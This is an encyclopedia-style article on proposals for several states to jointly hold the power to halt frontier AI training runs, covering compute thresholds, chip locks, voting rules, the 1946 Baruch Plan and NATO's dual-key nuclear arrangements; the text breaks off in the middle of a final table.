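# Multilateral authority to halt frontier AI training

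## What it means for states to share the power to halt AI training

Multilateral authority to halt frontier AI training is a proposed arrangement in which several states would jointly hold the power to stop the largest computations used to build AI. Some proposals would create a treaty body whose members vote. Others would fit AI chips with locks that stay open only while enough governments keep signing authorizations. No such authority exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical options, reports that the international proposals are at the conceptual or early negotiation stage and depend on chip mechanisms that engineers have not yet built to the necessary standard.

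States might want to share the power to halt AI training because each fears stopping alone. A government that slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals, as Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*. A halt that also binds its rivals, and that each side can check, would remove much of that fear.

A halt here means an order or an automatic lock that stops a training run or a class of runs, for a set time or until someone allows training to resume. A keyholder is a state or body whose signature or vote counts towards the decision.

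### Why states could stop a training run

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Chips run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, change the weights slightly, and repeat the process for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

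A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale yet attempted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took almost 10²⁷ floating-point operations, over 50 million times as many as the first GPT model of 2018, according to estimates in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips on which most AI runs, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Plans exist to bring 400,000 online next, PC Gamer reported in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

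FLOP measures the total computation in a training run, so regulators also need a measure of speed, FLOP per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites proposals for closer scrutiny at 10²⁵ FLOP for a single run or 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster at that speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours and would take about 116 days to do the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. The research institute Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. An authority would therefore usually have weeks or months to act after a run began.

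A shared power to halt training would act on hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep from others. The chips in a training run must also exchange results constantly and at high speed, so developers pack them into large data centres. Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that these limits are now pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single sites. An order to halt such a run may have to reach several places at once.

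Very few firms can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory. Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone probably has four times as many AI chips as all of China's companies together, according to Satariano, Mozur and colleagues. A halt today would mostly idle American chips and preserve a gap that China is trying to close.

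Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to switch off. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Satellites may miss smaller sites. Ownership records are also incomplete. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. GPT-6 Astra needed little more than 100,000 chips, so even the low end of that range could leave enough chips outside a halt to train a comparable model.

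Halting the use of a finished model would be much harder than halting its training. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few, so an authority that waited until a dangerous model existed would have to police small clusters everywhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore distinguishes the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict post-training (further training that adapts a model after the main run) and inference (running the model). Most designs for a halt leave existing models in use unless they are dangerous.

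Even control over training weakens with time. Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, the requirement falls tenfold in between about seven months and two years. A limit set in FLOP would have to be lowered regularly, and eventually the runs it had to catch would fit on clusters too small to find.

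### Four powers over a run

An authority could forbid a training run in advance, pause it, end it or allow it to resume. A treaty may grant only some of these powers. Of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four require an authority's approval before training, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid operating licence.

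Forbidding a training run in advance is the easiest power to write down. In the regime Barnett describes, states prohibit all training above a fixed amount of computation and gather large clusters into monitored data centres, where inspectors can check compliance. But nobody knows what a model will be able to do until a developer has trained it, so the authority has to judge by scale and will forbid some harmless runs along with the dangerous ones.

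States can wait for better evidence before ordering a pause, because a pause stops a run already under way. Developers save copies of the model's weights throughout training, so they can stop and later resume from the last copy. They lose time and the income their idle hardware would have earned, but little of the training already done.

Those copies also make it difficult to end a run permanently. The order would have to cover every saved set of weights, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Even a developer that had erased everything could not prove it to a suspicious foreign government. Other states can confirm only that particular chips are off or doing something else, so they cannot easily distinguish an ended run from one paused indefinitely.

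The power to allow a run to resume determines how long a halt lasts, but it gets less attention than the power to stop a run. If a pause expires after, say, 90 days, the states that want to extend it must win a second decision, whereas if it lasts until the authority lifts it, the states that want training to resume must win that decision. A government that would let other states vote on a 90-day pause might refuse an open-ended one, because its rivals could prolong it by never agreeing to lift it.

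### Voting to stop and consenting to continue

For a run that nobody has yet interrupted, states can require either a vote to stop, where training continues unless enough keyholders act to halt it, or consent to continue, where training stops unless enough keyholders keep approving it.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a simple example of consent to continue in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* He imagines a message that every data-centre chip must receive each minute: "If it doesn't come in from the authorities, then the system does not operate." An ordinary kill switch is a vote to stop, since the chip runs until a signal shuts it down. (The kill-switch bill now before the US Congress concerns developers' ability to shut down their own products, with no role for other states.)

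Either rule can work through law or through hardware. A treaty could require a data centre to switch off when its permit lapses, with on-site inspectors to verify this, or the chips could lock automatically. The first method is closer to ready. Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of data-centre controls as high and that of on-chip controls as low.

When every keyholder takes part, a rule that lets any k of n keyholders stop a run is equivalent to one that requires n − k + 1 signatures to continue it. Suppose s keyholders want to stop and the other n − s want to continue. Under the first rule, the run continues exactly when s is at most k − 1, which means that n − s is at least n − k + 1.

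If any two of three states can stop a run, the formula gives 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 signatures to continue. The run stops if two states withhold their signatures, but continues if only one does. If any two of five states can stop a run, it needs 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 signatures to continue. The full set of thresholds for three and five states is as follows.

| Number of states | Votes needed to stop | Equal to this many signatures to continue | Power of a single state |
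|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Can block continuation |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | No veto |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Can block a halt |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | Can block continuation |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | No veto |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | No veto |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | No veto |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | Can block a halt |

The word "veto" is ambiguous because its meaning depends on how many votes a halt requires. If one vote is enough, each state can veto continuing the run, but if the vote must be unanimous, each state can veto the halt. With only two states, there is no threshold between these, so the rule must let either state stop the run alone or let either state keep it going alone.

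A rule about who must sign a licence can obscure how hard a halt would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips, considers an operating licence that is valid if any one of several major states signs it. No chip could run without a government's signature, but the study notes that all the states would have to agree before anyone could disable a chip. A state that wanted to protect its own developers would only have to keep signing their licences.

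To block a decision that needs k votes out of n, a group of states must hold at least n − k + 1 votes. The study gives the figure as n − k, which is one too few, because the remaining k votes are enough to pass the decision. For example, if a decision needs the votes of three out of five states, it takes three states to block it, not two.

### The effect of silence

A vote to stop and consent to continue are equivalent only if every keyholder takes part. A keyholder may fail to respond because its government is between elections or at war, its signing key is lost, a communications link fails, or it prefers not to commit itself. Under a vote to stop, failing to respond has the same effect as choosing to continue, since it adds no vote to halt, but under consent to continue it has the same effect as choosing to halt.

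Whether training halts can depend on whether states must vote to stop it or consent to its continuing. Suppose there are three states and either decision requires two of them. One wants a halt, one wants to continue, and one does not answer. If stopping requires two votes, training continues because only one state has voted to stop. If training instead needs two signatures to continue, it stops, since only one state has signed.

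| Want to stop | Want to continue | Silent | Vote to stop (3 votes needed) | Consent to continue (3 signatures needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Stops | Stops |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Continues | Continues |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Continues | Continues |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Continues | Stops |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Continues | Stops |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | Continues | Stops |

One absence matters only when the other four states are evenly divided. With three absences, the views of the remaining two make no difference because neither side can reach three votes. In the bottom row, the run stops under the consent-to-continue rule even though no state has asked for a halt.

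Under consent to continue, a state can also deliberately stop a rival's training by not signing, and it need not give a reason or admit that it meant to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises this danger for devices that lock when their current software expires. A state could refuse to sign until it won concessions. If it had secretly freed its own chips from the lock, it could also withhold its signature to disable everyone else's. The paper also considers the opposite view, that development with global consequences should go ahead only with the consent of all the major parties.

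A vote to stop is biased towards letting training continue. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown harms competitiveness and disrupts operations. A government that shares in that harm, or fears being blamed for it, can let a run continue by doing nothing. A vote to stop is therefore more likely to let a dangerous run continue, while a rule requiring consent to continue is more likely to stop a harmless one.

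A vote to stop can also be faster, taking effect as soon as the last necessary vote arrives, while a refusal to sign takes effect only when the current approval expires. That happens within a minute in Nitzberg's example but could take months under a longer term. If approvals lasted three months, a nine-month run would need an initial approval and two renewals, and a state that changed its mind the day after a renewal would have to wait almost three months for its refusal to take effect.

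Requiring fewer states to sign for a training run to continue makes it less likely that absences will halt the run, but it also makes a deliberate halt harder. If all five states in a group must sign, the run stops when any one of them is absent or objects. If three signatures are enough, the run can continue with two states absent, but a halt requires three to refuse. If one signature is enough, the run can continue with four states absent, but a halt requires all five to refuse.

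## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the dispute over the veto

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of 1946 to put the world's dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, with punishments that no great power could veto. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union, which was building its own, refused, and the plan failed. The votes of 1946 suggest that majority rule appeals to states that expect to be in the majority. They fit this lesson better than the broader one often drawn from the plan's failure, that great powers never give up a veto.

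### An authority that would run the dangerous plants

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and keeping atomic energy peaceful. The American position grew out of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written by five consultants to the State Department. It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police a nuclear industry that stayed under national control, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. Its first task would be to own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium (chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

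The reason for going beyond inspection was technical. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's first report, *Report to the Security Council* (1946), found that making fuel for peaceful uses and for bombs is the same process until a very late stage. Inspectors could not reliably detect theft from an enrichment plant by comparing what went in with what came out, and they had almost no chance of finding a secret bomb workshop. International control therefore had to prevent anyone from accumulating the fuel. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that many proposals for international control began from this dual nature of nuclear energy.

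President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt, to present the American plan to the Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority. It would own or manage every activity that could threaten world security, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. It would license and inspect all other activities, such as running research reactors. Baruch expected the line between dangerous and harmless activities to move as knowledge grew, so the Authority would have to keep revising it, much as an AI authority would have to keep lowering a limit set in FLOP.

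Exclusive control also made inspection simpler. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, an inspector who found anyone else running one could establish a violation without proving what the plant was for. The Authority could also stop its own plants without asking a government. The UN Atomic Energy Commission thought inspection was enough for refineries, but it wanted inspectors to have the right to shut a refinery down at suitable times while they cleaned it out and accounted for the material. Officials could use this power without a vote by states.

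### Punishment without a veto

Baruch's main addition was automatic punishment for states that broke the rules, which went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for five kinds of violation, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants, and running a dangerous project without a licence.

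Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Each could therefore protect itself or an ally. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the Commission. The veto he meant would have blocked enforcement, so a state could have used it to keep its own illegal plant running but not to shut down another state's.

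Baruch argued that once the Authority had plants in several countries, a government might seize one and build a bomb too quickly to allow extended debate. He estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but that a government with a seized plant might have one within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He also limited his proposal to atomic energy, so the United States would have kept its veto on every other matter before the Council.

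The plan would take effect in stages. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so foreign inspectors would enter Soviet territory near the start. The United States would wait until the control system was working and the punishments were in place before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over what it knew.

### Gromyko's counter-proposal

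Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a ban on atomic weapons, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It reversed the order of Baruch's plan by having states first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of ratification, according to an American government summary in the nuclear archive of the advocacy group ICAAD. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so the three-month deadline would have applied to it alone. The Soviet proposal also kept the Security Council veto.

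At first, Gromyko proposed only that states punish violators within their own borders, according to a press report from that summer, Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with a list of earlier weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. At the end of July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko explained that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated. The Soviet Union, like any other permanent member, could have vetoed sanctions against itself.

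The Soviet position shifted in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through Stalin's papers. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed to Stalin that the Soviet Union call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, placed within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later.

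By the end of December Gromyko had gone further and called it "indisputable" that inspection bodies should follow their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases", but he still refused to give up the veto over sanctions. Both sides now accepted that a majority of states could direct inspectors, but still disagreed over whether a majority could punish a great power for violations the inspectors found.

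### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Commission had twelve members, the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. None could veto the Commission's decisions, which required only a majority of the members, or seven votes.

Ten states voted for the Commission's report on 30 December: the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. None voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, New York Herald Tribune, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*). Poland's delegate explained that his government considered agreement among the five great powers essential and that parts of the text lacked it. The abstentions spared the Commission an open split, but they had the same effect on the count as votes against because the report needed seven votes in favour.

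The ten states went further than Baruch had in June. They recommended that no government should be able to obstruct control or inspection by veto "or otherwise", and that no wilful violator should be able to use a veto to escape punishment. Several delegations had looked for wording that would achieve this without the word "veto". The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the disputed clauses, which would have shown how much the twelve states agreed on, but did not press the idea.

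The vote was not binding. It adopted recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them. Even if the Council had approved them, the treaty would have come into force only after the states necessary to its success had ratified it. Every great power could therefore have refused the treaty at the outset, and would have lost that ability only by joining.

In March 1947, the UN Security Council's *Resolution Concerning the First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1947) treated any agreement on separate parts of the report as preliminary, because each state's final acceptance depended on the whole plan. By then the plan had already failed, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, still endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, according to a summary in ICAAD's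 archive. Ten months later, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device.

### Why Moscow refused

Gromyko formally objected on legal grounds. The UN Charter gave the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and required the great powers to act together, and he argued that letting a majority punish one of them would undermine the Charter.

Moscow's practical objection was that it expected to lose the votes. Andrei Vyshinsky, arguing the Soviet case in the General Assembly, called the proposed agency an international trust that the United States would dominate through a guaranteed majority. A New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, summarises his speech. Truman drew the opposite conclusion from such majorities, calling the ten votes "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" in his January 1947 *Letter Accepting Resignation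 of Bernard M. Baruch*. The count doesn't show whether the ten were persuaded or merely aligned with Washington, but the distinction mattered little to a Soviet official trying to predict the next vote.

The order of the stages made the problem worse, because the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States would give up its stockpile only once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Molotov condemned the plan in October 1946 as a device for preserving the American monopoly. The UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted to decide when each stage was complete. If it kept its voting rule, seven states could have decided when the United States had to disarm, and Washington had just won ten votes. Moscow therefore faced an American majority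 that could have punished Soviet violations and also delayed American disarmament.

A fairer voting rule might not have changed the outcome. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and Holloway, writing for the Wilson Center, cautions that Stalin's close attention to the talks does not mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko concluded that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He was looking back forty years later, but his conclusion fits the programme Stalin was already running.

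Truman would not accept any agreement that eliminated American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to a history by the Los Alamos National Laboratory. American forces were demobilising quickly, and the US government saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe. Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and no voting rule could have satisfied both.

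### Vetoes and expected majorities

On 30 December, four of the five permanent members voted to remove a veto that they held themselves, which suggests that states are sometimes willing to give up vetoes. They risked little, because the report was not a treaty and Baruch had made the American offer subject to his country's constitutional processes. The vote still publicly committed them to a principle that would have applied to them.

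Those four accepted the principle because they could expect to be among the states deciding on punishment. The Soviet Union, which could expect to be the state accused, did not accept it. The later vote of 40 to 6 gave Moscow no reason to expect otherwise.

The expected majorities do not fully explain either country's position. The Soviet Union accepted majority decisions on inspection, where it would also have been outvoted, and the United States kept its veto on all other subjects despite its comfortable majority. The Soviet position makes sense if the consequences of losing a vote matter as well as the chance of losing it, because a hostile majority could send inspectors but could not punish the Soviet Union without its consent. The American position may reflect doubt that the majority would last for the life of a treaty. Seven of the Commission's twelve seats belonged to states without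 permanent places on the Council, and Mexico was about to leave the Commission when it voted.

It is also unclear how much the veto over punishment mattered. The Commission noted that a grave violation might justify self-defence, which the Charter allows without a prior Council vote. If the Soviet Union had seized an Authority plant, the United States could have claimed that right whatever the Council decided. Abolishing the veto would have given such action collective legal backing but could not have made war with a great power less dangerous.

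An authority over AI training whose members had no vetoes would face the same difficulty. A voting threshold that seems neutral can leave a state with few allies permanently outvoted, but raising it makes punishment easier to block. In a body of twelve, the Soviet Union and Poland could have blocked a decision together only if it required at least eleven votes, since 12 − 11 + 1 = 2. That rule would have protected Moscow from an American majority, but it would also have let any violator with one loyal ally escape punishment, which Baruch had set out to prevent.

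## NATO's dual-key nuclear weapons

From 1958 the United States shared control of some of its nuclear weapons with allies in NATO, the Western military alliance. Under a dual-key arrangement, both parties must act before either can use a weapon. The Baruch Plan was never adopted, but American and British officers used a two-key system for several years, and a looser version survives in Europe today. It is the closest working precedent for a switch controlled jointly by two governments. Copying it directly would weaken a halt on AI training, however, because either government could block the halt by refusing to turn its key, just as either could block a launch.

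### The Thor missiles in Britain

Thor was an American ballistic missile that could reach the Soviet Union from England. The American and British governments agreed in February 1958 to station it there, and by April 1960 Britain had 60 Thors, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead, at 20 sites, according to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000). Britain owned the missiles and paid almost all the running costs, as a minister later told Parliament (Hansard, 1983). The Royal Air Force (RAF) supplied the crews, and American officers kept custody of the warheads.

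A launch took 15 minutes. The crew checked the targeting data, raised the missile, fuelled it and switched it to internal power. Once they had received authenticated launch codes, two officers turned separate keys. The RAF officer's key started the missile's launch sequence and the US Air Force officer's key armed the warhead, so a nuclear strike required both.

Each officer took orders from his own government. The American order went from Strategic Air Command through an air division headquarters to the squadron, and the British order went from the Air Ministry through RAF Bomber Command. Britain could therefore refuse a launch without relying on an American headquarters to pass on the refusal. Crews could pause the countdown eight minutes before launch, with the missile unfuelled, or at two minutes, with it fuelled, so a squadron could prepare while the governments were still deciding.

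The keys had a political purpose too. The Labour opposition was attacking the government for its lack of control over American nuclear operations from British soil. During the negotiations, British officials asked for a clause, covering some of the missiles, that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

American custody soon became weaker than the agreement implied. The original plan was to store the warheads apart from the missiles, so that British crews could not use them without American help. But fetching and fitting the warheads would have taken 57 hours from the Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours from the main Thor bases, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently. From then on, the American key was almost the only American control. An adviser warned the US Secretary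 of State, Christian Herter, that an ally holding the other key could claim exclusive custody as plausibly as the United States could.

The mechanism also had faults. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to fix the problem on every missile. Another launch officer remembered looking for ways around the dual key as "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses before someone else did.

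Twigge and Scott conclude that the British veto was stronger than the American one. British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles without the Americans in a crisis, but it is "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal, because only one American serviceman took part in each launch. Neither veto had been tested in war when Britain retired its last Thor missiles in August 1963.

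### Jupiters and the weakness of American custody

The United States also placed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. These were under NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, whereas the Thors were under the two governments' air forces. Italy obtained a dual key for its Jupiters and then asked for a say over every other nuclear weapon on its territory. American officials tried to satisfy it with a vague promise to follow the Supreme Commander's procedures. Italy held out, and the United States gave way, according to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO would have decided to use nuclear weapons.

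For most other weapons, allies relied on an arrangement NATO had approved in December 1957. The United States would keep stocks of warheads in Europe and release them to allied forces in wartime. The agreements with individual allies gave the United States custody of the warheads, but a government paper of the time, *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile*, acknowledged that they neither defined nor implied how American control would work.

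In late 1960, members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the European bases and found that some allies could have launched American weapons on their own, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023). The danger was greatest with aircraft on quick-reaction alert, which stood ready to take off at short notice. A 1965 press report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, said the American commander in Paris was relying on commercial telephone lines to control warheads in Italy and elsewhere.

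Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, accompanied the legislators. At one base he saw American bombs on West German aircraft and told the American guard what to do if he feared someone was about to misuse them: "shoot at those things and don't worry about it" (quoted by Gizmodo). The United States had legal custody of the bombs, but in practice it relied on an armed guard to control them.

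The committee recommended better controls and the removal of the Jupiter missiles. The missiles were still in place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy and his officials worried that someone in Turkey might fire one without authorization.

### Coded locks

Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for better locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) shows that he had decided to resume by 1 May 1962. Five weeks later, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered permissive action links for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. A permissive action link is a lock on or inside a weapon that keeps it from working until someone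 enters the right code.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had written that the easiest task such a lock might perform was to stop a psychotic individual. It was harder to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis, and hardest to make a weapon useless to a foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner expected the available locks to deter troops, but he did not think they could fully defeat a seizure unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

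Kennedy chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options, which would cost about $23 million. Installation was due to finish in August 1964. Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs that were difficult to modify would instead get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. The memorandum did not specify a device for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield missile.

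An American officer had to carry a metal key to the missile, but the United States could keep a code at any level of command and send it only when it wanted the weapon used. If the code never arrived, the weapon stayed locked. Wiesner noted that in an emergency the government could also give the code to the American custodian at the base, which would restore the earlier readiness and the earlier degree of control. The lock's security therefore depended on who knew the code as well as on the hardware.

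According to Kristensen and colleagues, the American nuclear security expert Bruce Blair later claimed that for some 15 years anyone could easily have bypassed the locks, because it was apparently an open secret that the code was eight zeros. Blair wrote that the locks went into proper use in 1977. Modern versions take codes of six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

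The codes strengthened only American control. Host governments received no code, so their power to refuse still depended on their control of the aircraft, crews and bases.

### The bombs in Europe today

The American nuclear weapons now in Europe are air-dropped B61 bombs. The United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons on the continent in 1971. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that by 2023 about 100 remained, at six bases in five countries.

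| Host and base (2023) | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Kleine Brogel | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s |
| Netherlands, Volkel | 10–15 | Dutch F-16s |
| Germany, Büchel | 10–15 | German Tornados |
| Italy, Ghedi | 10–15 | Italian Tornados |
| Italy, Aviano | 20–30 | American F-16s |
| Turkey, Incirlik | 20–30 | American aircraft, which must fly in first |

Every host except Turkey was then buying the American F-35A to replace its older aircraft. Greece and Turkey also kept aircraft in reserve for the nuclear mission.

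The bombs sit in vaults beneath the floors of aircraft shelters. At Kleine Brogel, an American squadron guards and maintains them, and would hand them to the Belgian air force if ordered to. For a Belgian aircraft to drop one, the American president would have to authorise its use, the Americans would have to release and unlock it, and the Belgian government would have to let its pilot fly, so either government could stop the mission. At Aviano, the aircraft are American and Italy has no pilots to hold back, so its influence depends on its consent agreement and its control of the territory around the base. Turkey does not let the United States keep bombers permanently at Incirlik, so American crews would have to collect the bombs in a crisis or have them shipped elsewhere.

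NATO's published rule appears more collective. A 2022 alliance factsheet, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, requires explicit political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group for a nuclear mission, plus authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues could not see why releasing American bombs would need the prime minister's authorisation. They add that NATO owns no nuclear weapons and so has no authority to launch any.

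The Nuclear Planning Group, the committee in which allies discuss nuclear policy, first met in April 1967 with seven countries, three of them in rotating seats, according to NATO. Every ally except France now belongs. The alliance describes it as a forum for consultation and decisions in peacetime, crisis and conflict, but during the Cold War it did only peacetime planning, according to *No Annihilation Without Representation*. The allies had already accepted in the Athens Guidelines of 1962 that a Soviet nuclear attack would leave very little opportunity to consult. No lock on the bombs enforces a requirement for the group's approval, and the United States has long held that no president would accept a veto over American nuclear use.

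Recent changes have affected the weapons and the participants more than the rules of control. According to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the United States finished deploying a newer bomb, the B61-12, to Europe in 2024, and Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35As to join the sharing arrangement, with the mission starting in the early 2030s. Britain may already be a host again. The German news agency dpa reported in July that experts consider it quite possible that B61-12s have arrived at Lakenheath (carried in Lrytas' *NATO kuriamuose planuose* (2026)). *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) gives the current number of European hosts as "five-six".

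In June 2026 American officials were discussing further host countries, possibly Poland and the Baltic states, although no agreement was imminent, according to *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026). Hosting the bombs would not give these countries a share of American authority over them. In May 2026 NATO (2026) still described American control and custody of the bombs as "absolute".

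### The Multilateral Force

A host country could use its key to prevent a launch, but it could not launch the weapons alone. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, European governments began to doubt that an American president would use nuclear weapons to defend them once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. Some wanted a nuclear force that did not depend on American permission.

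The Multilateral Force was the best-known attempt to meet this demand without giving any single ally a bomb. Several allies would have shared a fleet of missile ships, while the United States kept a veto over launching the missiles. The veto defeated much of the purpose because it left the allies exposed to the American hesitation they feared. But removing it would have let other governments start a nuclear war that the United States had refused to join. The planners never settled who would operate the force or how any arrangement could override an American veto, according to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, and the allies dropped the idea in the mid-1960s.

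In 1962 NATO's Secretary General, Dirk Stikker, proposed that decisions on using nuclear weapons be made either by weighted votes or by a small group of states. The United States rejected both options. The strategist Klaus Knorr suggested in 1963 that all 15 allies should decide by consensus in peacetime and that five should decide by majority in war. Under Knorr's rule, three allies without nuclear weapons could have outvoted the United States and Britain and authorised the use of weapons that only those two possessed, but the majority would have had no way to force either country to launch them.

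Requiring all 15 allies to agree to a launch would have let any one of them block it. American officials feared that a Soviet surprise attack would succeed while the allies were still conferring. They offered the allies more consultation instead, which led to the Nuclear Planning Group.

The Soviet Union also wanted the United States to keep its veto, because it feared West Germany more than the United States and did not want the West Germans to control nuclear weapons. During the negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it accepted consultation within NATO after the United States promised never to give up its veto over launching its own weapons.

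Some allies did not want a key. Danish officials worried in the 1950s that if the public knew Denmark could influence a nuclear decision, the government would come under heavy pressure to refuse. West Germany wanted the Americans to consult it, but it also saw that letting many allies block a launch would make the threat to use nuclear weapons less believable. When American cruise missiles came to Britain in the early 1980s, ministers considered a new dual key but decided against it because they thought it would suggest a loss of confidence in the United States and lead Italy to demand the same. A government offered a vote on halting AI training might hesitate for similar reasons, because having a vote would also make it answerable for the result.

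### Two keys on an off switch

Whether a dual-key system is cautious depends on what happens when a key isn't turned. A Thor missile could launch only if both officers acted, so a disagreement, a lost message or a missing officer kept it on its launcher. A training run would already be under way, so if two governments both had to turn a key to stop it, the same disagreement or lost message would leave it running.

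| Rule | Neither government acts | One acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
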